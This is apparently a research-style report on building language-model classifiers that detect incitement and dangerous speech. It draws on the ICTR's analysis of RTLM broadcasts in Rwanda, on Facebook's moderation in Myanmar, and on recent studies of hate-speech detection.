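Activists had already detected the problem when they warned Facebook between 2013 and 2015. They named pages, explained the tactics and travelled to California to present their warnings, but Facebook kept only a handful of reviewers for a country with millions of users. A classifier does not by itself change which posts a ranking system promotes. Facebook could have used one to show flagged posts to fewer people, as it began to do in 2018, but that was a business decision that it could have made earlier and can reverse.

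The fall in removals after January 2025 is the clearest sign that detection is not the only constraint. Meta could still find hateful posts, but it decided that its systems were removing too much legitimate speech and used them less. Greater precision would weaken that reason for holding back, so better models could still change what the company does. Outsiders would need precision and recall figures for Burmese to know whether this had happened in Myanmar, and Meta does not publish them.

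## What a system must know about past violence

Anyone who read Burmese could have caught some of the worst posts Facebook missed in Myanmar, but others made sense only to people who knew the country. A detection system therefore needs some knowledge of past violence, and its builders have to decide how much. Rwanda is a good case to study because an international court examined what one radio station broadcast before and during a genocide, and ruled on some of the programmes individually. Its judgments suggest that a system has to know a conflict's vocabulary, recurring stories and grievances well. Knowing how the killers operated matters much less at first, but becomes important once killing has begun.

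### What RTLM broadcast

Rwanda's Hutu majority took power from a Tutsi elite in a revolution that began in 1959, and many Tutsi fled abroad. In 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army drawn mainly from these refugees, went to war with the government. RTLM, a private radio station owned largely by members of the ruling party, began broadcasting in July 1993. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the president's plane. Over the next three months soldiers and Hutu militias killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi.

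The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), set up by the UN, tried RTLM's executives. Its 2003 trial judgment, *The Prosecutor v. Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze*, quotes many of the programmes in translation. The judgment's glossary lists several words with both an ordinary or military meaning and a murderous one. *Inkotanyi* meant an RPF soldier and *ibyitso* meant accomplices, but speakers sometimes used either word for Tutsi in general. *Gukora*, "to work", sometimes meant killing Tutsi. *Inyenzi* means cockroach, and was also the name of a group of refugees who had tried to overthrow the government that followed the 1959 revolution. In March 1994 the station's editor-in-chief, Gaspard Gahigi, referred to a different pest when he warned one district of the capital, Kigali, that a weevil had crept in.

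RTLM also used accusation in a mirror, blaming the other side in advance. On 3 April 1994 Noël Hitimana, one of its journalists, predicted that the RPF would do "a little something" in Kigali over Easter and would act again on 7 and 8 April, with bullets and grenades. By 7 April people on the government's side were killing civilians in the city.

Wording alone does not distinguish such a claim from an honest warning. The RPF was at war with the government, and prosecution witnesses agreed that it had secret brigades inside Rwanda. The trial judges accepted that fear of the rebels was a valid subject for public discussion, but objected that RTLM cast suspicion on civilians with little or no evidence. On 31 March, for example, the station read out the names, ages and schools of 13 students, aged 13 to 18, who it claimed had joined an RPF brigade.

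Naming people on air could get them killed. François-Xavier Nsanzuwera, then the prosecutor in Kigali, testified that on 7 or 8 April RTLM broadcast a car's number plate and told the men at roadblocks in one neighbourhood to watch for it. Men at a roadblock killed all four people in the car almost immediately afterwards.

### How the judges decided what the words meant

The tribunal had set its test for incitement in an earlier case against Jean-Paul Akayesu, a local mayor. Incitement to genocide must be direct, but direct incitement can be implicit. Directness depends mainly on whether the intended audience "immediately grasped the implication", given Rwanda's language and culture.

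In the RTLM case, the judges had to decide whether calls to fight the *inkotanyi* were calls to attack Tutsi. They relied on other broadcasts that equated the two, and on witnesses who described how listeners had understood them. Two historians also testified as experts. Alison Des Forges, a historian of Rwanda, explained what statements about ethnicity meant at a time when Hutu extremists were threatening a minority, and Jean-Pierre Chrétien analysed how particular broadcasts encouraged fear and rumour.

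A linguist, Mathias Ruzindana, gave evidence too. Ferdinand Nahimana, one of the executives, objected on appeal that Ruzindana was not independent because the prosecutor had employed him to select, transcribe and translate the broadcasts. Nahimana also argued that Des Forges lacked the language skills to interpret them. A training set built from translated speech is open to the same two objections. The tribunal sometimes checked translations very carefully. *Translation Issues at the ICTR* (Opinio Juris, 2006) describes a trial involving rape in which the judges went through the Kinyarwanda expressions in the transcript with the court's interpreters before accepting the English.

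In 2007 the ICTR appeals judges approved the use of context. They held that ambiguity to outsiders doesn't matter if the meaning was clear to the intended audience, but that a message that is still ambiguous in context cannot support a conviction. They then examined individual broadcasts from before 6 April.

| Date in 1994 | What RTLM broadcast | What the appeals judges concluded |
|---|---|---|
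| 1 January | Tutsi want to take back power by force or tricks | Encouraged ethnic hatred, and was perhaps an implicit call to act |
| 5 January | Mockery of RPF members and Tutsi | Contained no direct incitement to genocide |
| 1 February | "Tutsis and the RPF are the same" | Equated the two, but was not direct incitement |
| 14 March | The name of an alleged RPF member, and those of his family | Perhaps an implicit call to kill the children |
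| 15 March | The names of civilians said to be allies of the RPF | Perhaps intended to incite violence against Tutsi |
| 16 March | Listeners will take up "any weapon, spears, bows" against the *inkotanyi* | Could mean an attack on Tutsi if one considered other broadcasts, but this was not proved |

None of the six was proved beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction, but an analyst trying to prevent a massacre would have wanted to know about at least four of them. Chrétien testified that a tribunal investigator later traced the man named on 14 March and learned that his whole family had died in the genocide, including the children whose names Gahigi had read out. If developers train a classifier only on speech that courts have found criminal, it will learn to ignore speech that only might be dangerous, which is often all that anyone can say about it before the killing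 starts.

The judges also knew that a genocide had followed. The appeals judges accepted this as one possible sign of how the audience had understood a speech, though never as sufficient proof. A warning system cannot have this hindsight, so its monitors need people who can report how listeners are interpreting a broadcast now.

### Four kinds of knowledge

The knowledge that the judges used can be sorted into four kinds, which matter for different tasks.

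| Kind of knowledge | Example from Rwanda | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and its history | *Inkotanyi* can mean a rebel soldier or any Tutsi | Classifying posts and broadcasts |
| Narratives that justify killing | Tutsi are plotting to retake power and have accomplices everywhere | Classifying speech that contains no slur |
| Local grievances and anniversaries | Forced labour for Tutsi before 1959, and the revolution itself | Judging how an audience will react, and when |
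| Operational detail of the killing | Roadblocks, identity cards, broadcast names and number plates | Recognising preparations, documenting crimes, prosecuting |

The first three kinds explain nearly everything in the broadcasts from before 6 April. The meaning of the 16 March programme, for example, depends on who the *inkotanyi* are. On 1 January a presenter warned listeners that they were losing what they had fought for in '59, which means little to someone who has never heard of the revolution. Neither broadcast requires knowledge of how militias kill. Some later broadcasts required hardly any background. On 4 June Kantano Habimana called for the extermination of the *inkotanyi* because they "belong to one ethnic group", and told listeners to identify them by their height and noses.

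The evidence that a system needs to know about anniversaries is the weakest. The trial judges found that the assassination of Burundi's president in October 1993 affected RTLM's programming, but they regarded such events as moments when an existing pattern intensified. A calendar of sensitive dates could help a monitoring group decide when to add staff. The judgments contain no evidence that it would help classify a particular message.

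Other broadcasts show that a system sometimes can't detect incitement without knowing how the killings are carried out. Nsanzuwera testified that in May 1994 RTLM appealed to patriotic Tutsi to leave their hiding places and join their Hutu comrades at the roadblocks. Charles Kalinjabo, a professor, was one of those who went. RTLM then told listeners not to search houses for the enemy, because the enemy was at the roadblocks, and Kalinjabo died at one of them. Another witness heard the station tell Tutsi to return home because a search for guns was about to take place, and most of those who obeyed died.

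The appeal to patriotic Tutsi contained no slur and no demand for violence. A classifier that processed Kinyarwanda well and had detailed information about the events of 1959 might still have labelled it a message of reconciliation. To detect the danger, it also needed the information that militias were killing Tutsi at roadblocks. That information belongs to the operational category, but it was only a few weeks old and would have come from current reports rather than a history book.

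The first three kinds are therefore most of what a system needs before mass violence begins, but this is much less true once it is under way. Even then, a system that screens speech needs to know only things like who controls the roads and whom they are looking for. It does not need to know how weapons work or how a massacre is carried out, which some models refuse to discuss anyway. Investigators and prosecutors do need fine detail, because they must connect particular people to particular deaths.

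All this evidence comes from one country and from broadcasts that lawyers chose for a trial. A direct test would give the same classifier each kind of knowledge in turn and measure which raised its recall on real speech.

### What models know about past atrocities

Much of this history is already in language models, because their training data include court records, books and news. Several studies have checked how accurately chatbots recall it. *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial* (Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemini 1.5 Pro in November 2024 with yes-or-no questions based on common denialist claims. It used nine questions about each of four atrocities, in English and in one other language, and 37 of the 370 answers were wrong.

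| Atrocity and language | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holodomor, the 1932–33 famine in Soviet Ukraine (English and Ukrainian) | 90 | 2 | 2% |
| Holocaust (English and German) | 90 | 5 | 6% |
| Rwanda (English and French) | 90 | 10 | 11% |
| Cambodia (English) | 45 | 2 | 4% |
| Cambodia (Khmer) | 55 | 18 | 33% |

The gap between English and Khmer is the most important result, because the questions in both languages were largely the same and covered the same events. Some of the Khmer errors repeated denialist stories. One answer from Llama, for instance, blamed the Cambodian genocide on the Vietnamese and used a derogatory word for them that appeared in one version of the question. Other errors were unrelated to history. Mixtral could barely process Khmer and produced answers such as "Angkor Wat". When the researchers repeated the test four months later, eight wrong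 answers had become right, six of them Mixtral's in Khmer. They asked about Rwanda in French, so the results don't show how the models perform in Kinyarwanda.

Eight of the ten errors on Rwanda came from one question, which asked whether the tribunal had convicted Théoneste Bagosora, an army colonel often described as the mastermind of the genocide, of conspiracy to commit genocide. The tribunal convicted him of genocide and crimes against humanity, but not of conspiracy. Only two of the ten answers were right. (The paper's text gives six wrong answers out of eight, but its total of 37 errors implies eight out of ten.) People who deny that anyone planned the genocide cite the missing conspiracy conviction, so a human rights group that repeated a chatbot's mistake would give them an easy way to discredit its report.

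Parts of the answer key are debatable. Llama answered that it was an open question whether Hutu refugees in Zaire were victims of genocide in 1996–97. The researchers marked this answer wrong but described it as "not inaccurate".

Open questions leave more room for error. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) tested chatbots on Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, and the highest rate of full agreement with the researchers' answers was about 50%. When asked how many Jews the Nazis killed at Babyn Yar in September 1941, ChatGPT gave a range of 30,000 to 60,000. The established figure is about 33,000. Answers were worse for less famous episodes. One tested application, Bing Chat, was renamed in 2023, and the five models in the other study are also out of date. Current models may do much better, but the pattern is a reason to test them on obscure events and in local languages before relying on them.

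For a classifier that looks for incitement, a wrong casualty figure does little harm, but adopting the perpetrators' description of the victims is more serious. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) has a useful grading rule, under which an answer fails if it misidentifies the victims in a way that fits the perpetrators' story, such as calling political dissidents merely "criminals". On 9 June 1994 Habimana reported on air that over a hundred *inkotanyi* (rebels) lay dead in a mosque. The trial judges thought listeners might well have understood him to mean Tutsi civilians, who were then sheltering in places of worship. A model that summarised the broadcast as "more than 100 rebels killed" would be faithful to his words but hide a probable massacre.

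### Should developers filter this material out?

Training data also contain hate speech and propaganda. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, searched for extremist text in a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, a public English-language collection used to train the OLMo family of models. Four open-weight models flagged texts that met any of three definitions of extremism, and GPT-4o mini rechecked them. Mattheis, a specialist in extremism, then read 30 of the texts that Gemma 4, one of the four models, had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed.

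She judged ten of the 30 to be extremist and six more to be hate speech. The researchers therefore estimate that about one document in 2,000 is extremist or hateful. Even if they have overcounted tenfold, the whole collection would contain hundreds of thousands of such documents. They treat the estimate as a minimum because they could not recheck the documents that the models had passed over.

The main argument for removing such text is that models can memorise passages and repeat them, sometimes without indicating that the source is propaganda. Later safety training doesn't fully prevent this. But a model that has rarely seen extremist language may be bad at recognising it. Nikolaev and Mattheis note that models are already poor at identifying fringe political positions because they have few examples to learn from. They leave open whether developers should remove the material or keep it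 with proper context, and they did not test how removal affects detection.

Their own figures show how inaccurate a filter could be. After two rounds of automated checks, 14 of the 30 texts were neither extremist nor hate speech. Four were news reports and one argued against extremism. Another four were political discussions from outside Europe and North America, which Mattheis could not classify without knowing the local context. These four may be the most valuable texts in the sample for atrocity work, but a filter would delete them because it lacked that context. A filter that worked document by document might also remove the RTLM judgment, which reprints many calls to kill, and keep a politely worded denial of the genocide.

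Filtering training data is easiest to justify for practical instructions on violence and for propaganda that circulates without commentary. A group that needs the propaganda can supply it to the model under controlled access. Court judgments, histories and reporting should stay in, since they explain propaganda as well as quoting it. Even with these sources included, the training data has little on many conflicts, because of the same unequal media coverage that weakens forecasts.

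### Writing a codebook with local experts

Users can put facts that a language model lacks in the prompt. They usually start with a codebook, which defines each label, gives examples and explains how to decide borderline cases. Human annotators and language models can both work from it.

The best source of content is people who live with the speech in question. For Burma Monitor and Progressive Voice's *Hate Speech Ignited* (2020), a study of Myanmar, more than 35 people from local organisations and a Harvard law clinic discussed their experience at two meetings of several days each in 2019. They identified six recurring narratives:

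- ethnic minorities and non-Buddhists threaten race, religion and country
- Islam is a violent foreign religion that seeks to overpower Buddhism
- Muslim men prey on women in order to convert them and their children
- only a strong military can protect the nation
- a biased international community is interfering in the country
- activists who question any of this are "race traitors" and foreign agents

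An outsider who wrote a codebook around attacks on protected groups would probably leave out the last three. Local experts also have limits. Many of the people consulted were at risk of attack for their work, and the study warns that content moderators can be prejudiced themselves. A codebook for a divided country needs contributors from more than one community and should record where they disagree.

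A language model can draft a definition of hate-based rhetoric for a detection system. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3 to break the concept down into sentence patterns with slots to fill, such as a text that refers to a target group and conveys a hateful expression towards it. o3 produced one draft from a single prompt. For the other, several copies of o3 reviewed the literature and played experts in a discussion. A human expert scored both drafts and a third version, which the researchers had adapted from published work. All three scored 1 out of 5 for clarity. On fine distinctions, the o3 drafts scored 3 and the researchers' version scored 1.

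These scores come from only one expert, who was also a co-author, so they are a rough guide. They still suggest that a drafted codebook needs heavy editing before anyone applies it. The pattern quoted above also lacks fields for the speaker, date and audience, which it would need before anyone could use it to distinguish one use of *inkotanyi* from another.

### From a term to a rule

A lexicon supplements the codebook with the history of individual words. A translation alone is of little use. For example, "cockroach" correctly translates *inyenzi* but explains almost nothing about the genocide. An entry based on the tribunal's glossary and findings might look like this:

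| Field | Entry for *inyenzi* |
|---|---|
| Literal meaning | Cockroach |
| Sense 1, from 1959 | Group of refugees set up to overthrow the new government |
| Sense 2, early 1990s | Sympathiser of the RPF |
| Sense 3, early 1990s to 1994 | Any Tutsi. Some RTLM broadcasts before 6 April 1994 implied this, and many did afterwards |
| Harmless uses | Insects, history, testimony, quoting the word to condemn it |
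| Related terms | *Inkotanyi*, *ibyitso*, *gukora* |
| Review | Date of last check, and who made it |

A rule then tells the classifier what to do with the word:

1. If the text is about insects or history, or quotes the word in order to report or condemn it, do not flag it.
2. If the text applies the word to living people, flag it as possible hate speech. If it seems to mean armed fighters, send it to a reviewer together with the speaker's earlier statements.
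3. If the text also tells people to search, guard or attack, or identifies a person, vehicle or hiding place, alert a reviewer at once.

Shortly after 6 April, Hitimana told residents of several named neighbourhoods to look carefully for *inyenzi* in the woods of Mburabuturo. He said nothing about weapons and asked listeners to search a particular place, so step 3 applies. The trial judges reasoned similarly, finding that listeners might well have taken this as a call to hunt Tutsi refugees.

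A few days later a witness confronted Hitimana outside an Islamic centre where hundreds of Tutsi were sheltering, and asked why he was calling the witness's neighbours *inyenzi*. A keyword filter would treat this protest and the broadcast alike, but step 1 excludes the protest. The rule could still miss RTLM's invitation to the roadblocks, in which the station mentioned *inkotanyi* only to say that it was inviting Tutsi who were not *inkotanyi*.

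Retrieval can cover some of what a lexicon leaves out. A search tool finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model classifies a message. For the broadcast of 16 March 1994, a search of RTLM's earlier programmes could have found the statement, made six weeks earlier, that Tutsi and the RPF were the same. The appeals judges similarly said that broadcasts from 1993 could help explain how listeners understood those of 1994.

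If the tool mostly returns documents about Rwanda, the model may overestimate how closely other conflicts resemble Rwanda's, so the tool should first search the records of the country being assessed. Case files can also contain witnesses' names, which should never be put into a system that outsiders can query.

### Why lexicons age

Words can change meaning faster than a list of them is updated. Nahimana cited two witnesses to argue that *inyenzi* and *inkotanyi* had referred only to RPF fighters before 6 April 1994, but the judges found that some broadcasts before that date had used them for Tutsi in general. Even people who were there could disagree by months about when the meaning changed, so an undated entry is bound to be wrong for some of the texts it is applied to. A group monitoring Kinyarwanda today could not assume that any of the 1994 senses still holds and would have to ask current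 speakers.

Enforcement speeds up changes in vocabulary, because people can switch to other words, as they could after Facebook banned *kalar*. Publishing a lexicon makes detection easier to avoid, because people can look up which words and spellings to drop. A government could also use the list to find and punish people who quote the words in protest.

If the list is kept secret, small monitoring groups would each have to rebuild it, and nobody outside could check whether it was biased against one community. A reasonable compromise is to publish the narratives, the historical meanings of terms and the rules for recognizing harmless uses, while sharing new code words and spelling variants only with trusted partners. Narratives are harder to abandon than words, because a propagandist can quickly replace "cockroach" but still has to persuade the audience that their neighbours are about to attack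 them.

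## Classifying posts for incitement with a language model

Once a monitoring group has a codebook and a lexicon, it can build a classifier. The group samples posts, turns the codebook into decision rules, labels a test set, chooses a model, measures its errors and sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. Recent models do well on English test sets for hate speech but worse on ordinary posts, where hate speech is rare. The few tests that treat incitement as a separate category used older models.

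### Sampling the posts

A random sample of posts shows how common incitement is, but it contains too few examples to train or test a classifier. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, with three people labelling each tweet. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate speech. At those rates, 10,000 random posts would contain about 29 hateful posts and two or three violent ones.

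Researchers therefore search for likely cases first. In *A Community-Centric Perspective for Characterizing and Detecting Anti-Asian Violence-Provoking Speech*, Verma, Grover and colleagues (2024) studied speech that explicitly or implicitly promotes violence against Asians. They collected 418,999 tweets from 2020 to early 2023 that combined a Covid-19 term with an anti-Asian keyword. They wrote their codebook using the 4,076 tweets that contained phrases from a list they had expanded from the Dangerous Speech Project's guide. They wanted more varied posts for labelling, so they trained a model on 64 examples, scored the whole collection with it and drew 1,000 posts at random from those that scored at least 0.9. A check of 200 suggested that about 30% of posts scoring this high promoted violence.

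The keyword search also missed posts that called Asians only "they" or "them", a common way to avoid moderation, and the scoring removed posts the first model failed to recognise. Recall measured on the filtered sample will therefore be too high, so a monitoring group should also test on a random sample from the channels it follows. It should save each post's thread, account details and time, because the platform may delete them before anyone needs them.

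### Writing the policy as decision rules

A definition of incitement doesn't settle how to classify a quotation, a song lyric or a slur between friends. The rule for *inyenzi* described earlier dealt with such harmless uses first. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, tested this order on hate speech. They gave a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a dataset's official definitions. A larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, then wrote rules based on the small model's mistakes on 480 labelled posts. The rules put exceptions before violations, and each stated when it did not apply. The small model had to cite the rule behind each decision, so the researchers could count how many errors each rule fixed and how many it introduced.

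On 500 new posts from HateXplain, a dataset of Twitter and Gab posts, adding the rules to the definitions raised macro-F1 from 0.59 to 0.68. The rules fixed 79 errors and introduced 37. With them, the model wrongly flagged 17% of the non-hateful posts that mentioned a protected group, down from 41% with definitions alone. On a second dataset, which contains many implied stereotypes, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.74. But the model wrongly flagged 5 of the 27 non-hateful posts that mentioned a protected group, up from 2, because most of the rules for that dataset aimed to catch hate the model had missed.

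Definitions without detailed rules are much less dependable. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested seven low-cost or specialised models on four English datasets, giving them each dataset's own definition of hate speech. Adding the definition changed up to 28% of a model's labels. Agreement with the human labels improved significantly in 8 of 28 comparisons and worsened in another 8. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) studied posts from the social network Bluesky. They found that detailed rules with exceptions roughly halved the number of posts models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Examples of past decisions worked about as well as rules, but cost about three times as much with commercial models.

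Rules for incitement have to cover more than explicit calls. The pattern that OpenAI's o3 drafted for Agarwal and colleagues requires a call for action that demands or predicts harm to a target group. This separates incitement from insult, but many inflammatory messages contain no call. Virginia Tech's 2025 account of a study by Vaibhav Garg and colleagues lists three types of inciting speech on X, Gab and WhatsApp:

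- exhortation, a direct call for violence, discrimination or a boycott
- identity-based incitement, which uses a person's beliefs or affiliations to provoke action against them
- imputed misdeeds, which recounts a group's alleged wrongs to justify retaliation

Only exhortation fits o3's pattern well. Garg's team also describes three parties to inciting speech: an instigator, an intermediary and a target. An insult needs only a speaker and a target, so a rule for incitement should address whom the speaker wants to act.

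### One post under the six Rabat factors

Suppose the Orrin, an invented minority, run most of the stalls in a market town. On a Tuesday someone posts: "The Orrin poisoned our wells and the police did nothing. Thursday is market day. Bring your brothers and help us clean up." The table shows what an assessor can learn from the words alone, and then from the same words in two different sets of circumstances.

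| Rabat factor | From the words alone | Secretary of a stallholders' club, in a quiet month | Militia commander, the day after a killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A grievance about wells | No recorded violence in the district this year | Gunmen killed two Orrin traders near the market on Monday |
| Speaker | Unknown | No authority over anyone armed | Leads 200 armed men |
| Intent | Hostile to the Orrin, but "clean up" is unclear | Earlier "clean-ups" ended with photos of rubbish bags | Earlier "clean-ups" drove Orrin families out of two villages |
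| Content and form | Blames a whole group, names a day and place, calls people there | The same | The same |
| Extent | Unknown | A chat with 40 members | A public channel with 30,000 followers, many of them local |
| Likelihood | Unknown | Low | High: armed followers, a set date and a recent killing |

When a model has only the words of a post, the best answer is "possible incitement, context needed". Developers often don't allow this answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) asked models for a yes or no and treated replies such as "Cannot be determined without context" as invalid. A monitoring group should include that reply among its labels.

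The secretary's post is not incitement under the Rabat test because it fails at least the intent and likelihood criteria. It is still hate speech, since it blames a whole group for poisoning wells. The commander's post plausibly meets all six criteria, and a person should review it immediately.

Changing one fact at a time shows how much each matters. If the secretary writes the same words the day after the killing, the intent is no worse, but angry readers could take the post as an invitation to attack. That makes it dangerous speech, though probably not a crime. If the commander writes them in a quiet month, the speaker and the intent are just as worrying, but violence on Thursday is less likely.

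Account data list the speaker's role, following and past posts, and event data record the killing. A program can add both to the prompt as short, dated entries. If the event records arrive a week late, the model will assess the commander's post as though the killing had not happened. None of the tests described below included such data, so how much the data would help is unknown.

Information about the speaker can also cause a model to mislabel posts. In *Who Speaks Matters* (2024), four models changed some of their hate speech labels when researchers added markers of the speaker's ethnicity. Developers can test for this by swapping the names of two groups in the same posts and counting how many labels change.

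The Rabat test requires all six of its criteria, but asking a model about each one separately and flagging only posts with six yeses would miss a lot of incitement. If the model answered each question correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would flag only 53% of true incitement. Paschalides and colleagues split the decision into two or three questions and combined the answers with a fixed rule. On three datasets, this significantly improved results in 6 of 30 comparisons and worsened them in 11. On a fourth, one small model's recall fell from 0.76 to 0.17. The separate answers are more useful for showing a reviewer why the model flagged a post.

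### Labelling a test set

Verma and colleagues recruited 120 people in the United States and Canada who identified as Asian. Each read the codebook and had to label five practice posts correctly before starting. Three people then labelled each of the 1,000 posts, at a total cost of about $760. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.72 for hateful speech and 0.66 for violence-provoking speech.

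In a divided country, the annotators should come from more than one community, as should the contributors to the codebook. Annotators should see the same account and event data as the model, because otherwise the test compares judgments based on different evidence.

Researchers often discard posts on which annotators disagree, which makes the test easier. Verma and colleagues counted a post as violence-provoking if at least two of the three annotators said so, and as not violence-provoking only if none did. Judging by their published counts, more than half of the 1,000 posts got exactly one vote and were excluded. A monitoring group will see many such borderline posts, so it should keep them in the test set and report the model's results on them separately.

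### Choosing a classifier

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | Fast, cheap and easy to inspect | Flags quotations and misses unlisted words |
| Small classifier, fine-tuned on labelled posts | Cheap for each post, and strong on material like its training data | Needs labels, and retraining when the policy changes |
| General model with a prompt | Needs no training and can take account and event data into consideration | Costs more and often flags too much |
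| Model that takes a policy as input | Users can change the policy at any time | Slow, and may not apply the policy faithfully |

Fine-tuning means adjusting a model's parameters with labelled examples. It works best when the posts to be classified resemble those examples. In tests by Paschalides and colleagues, the small language model DistilBERT reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 to 0.82 on the dataset it had trained on. After training on one collection of social media comments, it scored 0.27 on HateCheck, a set of test cases written by researchers to probe specific abilities. A fine-tuned model can still beat a general one on posts like those it was trained on, as *Old wine in old glasses* (Kermani, Oudlajani and colleagues, 2026) found for Persian tweets.

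Larger models also gain from fine-tuning. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, combined 915 threatening texts with 1,000 harmless ones. A fine-tuned Mistral 7B reached an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.78 for BERT, an older and smaller model. The gap widened when threats were rarer. With 5,000 harmless texts, the scores fell to 0.84 and 0.59.

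In a new conflict, nobody has yet labelled thousands of posts, so a group would normally start with a general or policy-reading model. It could later train a cheaper model on its reviewers' labels.

### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify content under a policy the user writes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the models take the policy and a piece of content as input, then generate a chain of reasoning followed by a conclusion about where the content falls under the policy. If the conclusions are poor, the user edits the policy and runs the model again without retraining it. A conventional classifier is never given the policy and can only infer it from the thousands of labelled examples that developers collect to train it.

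The approach came from Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained it by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. For the market post, the policy would contain the rules and exceptions, and the content would be the post with its account and event data. A group can run the models on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send sensitive material to a provider.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results for a test in which a model had to apply several policies to each text. An answer counted as correct only if it was right under every policy.

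| Model | Texts correct under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |

Accuracy on a single policy must be higher than these figures. OpenAI published no separate score for incitement. It states that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the models, and that the models are too slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content. The models' reasoning can include rules that are not in the policy, so a reviewer has to compare it with the policy text.

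Other models marketed for safety work may not be able to apply a new policy at all. In tests by Majumdar and colleagues on random Bluesky posts, Llama Guard, which Meta built to screen chatbot conversations, scored an F1 of 0.14, while the general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44. Llama Guard still scored lower than that model when given Bluesky's full policy.

### Detecting incitement compared with hate speech

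Verma and colleagues used the same labelled posts to train and test models on two tasks, detecting hateful speech and detecting violence-provoking speech. Mixtral, an open-weight model given 16 examples in its prompt, did best on hateful speech with an F1 of 0.89, but it reached only 0.62 on violence-provoking speech. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-large did best on that second task with 0.70 (the abstract gives 0.69). These models are now several generations old, so the gap between the two tasks is more informative than the scores.

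Even 0.70 overstates performance on violence-provoking posts, because the F1 scores are averages over both classes. RoBERTa's accuracy was 87%, slightly less than a program would get by always answering "no". Together these figures imply that the F1 for the violence-provoking class alone was a little under 0.5. The test was also easy in one respect, because only 173 of the 2,034 negative examples were hateful posts that did not provoke violence. Most of the others were neutral or anti-racist tweets from an earlier dataset.

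The model's errors came mainly from those hateful posts. They contained as much swearing and negative emotion as the violence-provoking posts, so neither feature could distinguish the two kinds. The posts differed in what they urged people to do. A current language model should tell them apart better than RoBERTa, but nobody appears to have rerun the comparison with one.

Garg's team reported 86% "efficacy" for its own model on WhatsApp messages. Virginia Tech's account does not define "efficacy", so the figure can't be compared with an F1 score.

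### Antisemitism as a test case

Patel and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 11,315 tweets, of which human annotators had labelled 17% antisemitic. Both the annotators and the models used the definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), which critics dispute mainly because of its examples about Israel. The best result was an F1 of 0.66, from Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers ran each tweet 30 times, took the majority answer, and used a prompt that led the model through five steps:

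1. Break the post into parts.
2. Look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotation or news reporting.
3. Decide whether the author is promoting antisemitism or drawing attention to it.
4. Compare the post with the definition and its examples.
5. Judge the author's attitude towards Jews.

The researchers then removed one step at a time. Steps 2, 3 and 5 helped every model, while most models may have done slightly better without step 4, the comparison with the definition. All eight models are more than a year old, but the result agrees with the later finding that definitions alone don't reliably help.

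*Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 3B, both released in 2024, on reports of incidents rather than posts. The main dataset was about 9,000 descriptions from two American organisations. Definitions in the prompt helped most with rhetoric, such as old conspiracy stories, while labelled examples helped most with acts, such as assault. A group that classifies both speech and events may therefore need different prompts for each. The test excluded incidents whose only label concerned hostility to Israel, so it does not cover the most disputed cases.

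### Tests of newer models

The table combines results for three commercial models from 2026. The score is F1 for unsafe posts on the Bluesky dataset and macro-F1 on the others.

| Material | Share in the target category | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, written test cases | 69% | GPT-6 Sol | 0.98 |
| Dynamic, texts written to fool classifiers | 55% | GPT-6 Sol | 0.90 |
| HateXplain, posts from Twitter and Gab | 31% | GPT-6 Sol | 0.78 |
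| MHS, comments from three platforms | 24% | GPT-6 Sol | 0.68 |
| Bluesky, posts the platform had labelled | 84% | Gemini 3.5 | 0.92 |
| Bluesky, random posts | 2.7% | Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 |
| Bluesky, random posts | 2.7% | GPT-5.6 | 0.41 |

The highest score is on HateCheck's written test cases, and the two lowest are on random posts. The Bluesky rows show the effect of the base rate. Gemini 3.5's precision was 0.88 on posts the platform had already labelled and 0.55 on random posts. GPT-5.6 raised about two false alarms for each correct flag in the random sample. That sample had only 27 unsafe posts, and "unsafe" included pornography and self-harm as well as threats and intolerance, so it is only a rough guide to hate speech. On the much larger sample of tweets, Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 could catch most hate speech only at very low precision.

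Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. On MHS, a two-billion-parameter model beat GPT-6 Sol by 12 points, which would be odd if the test measured only language ability.

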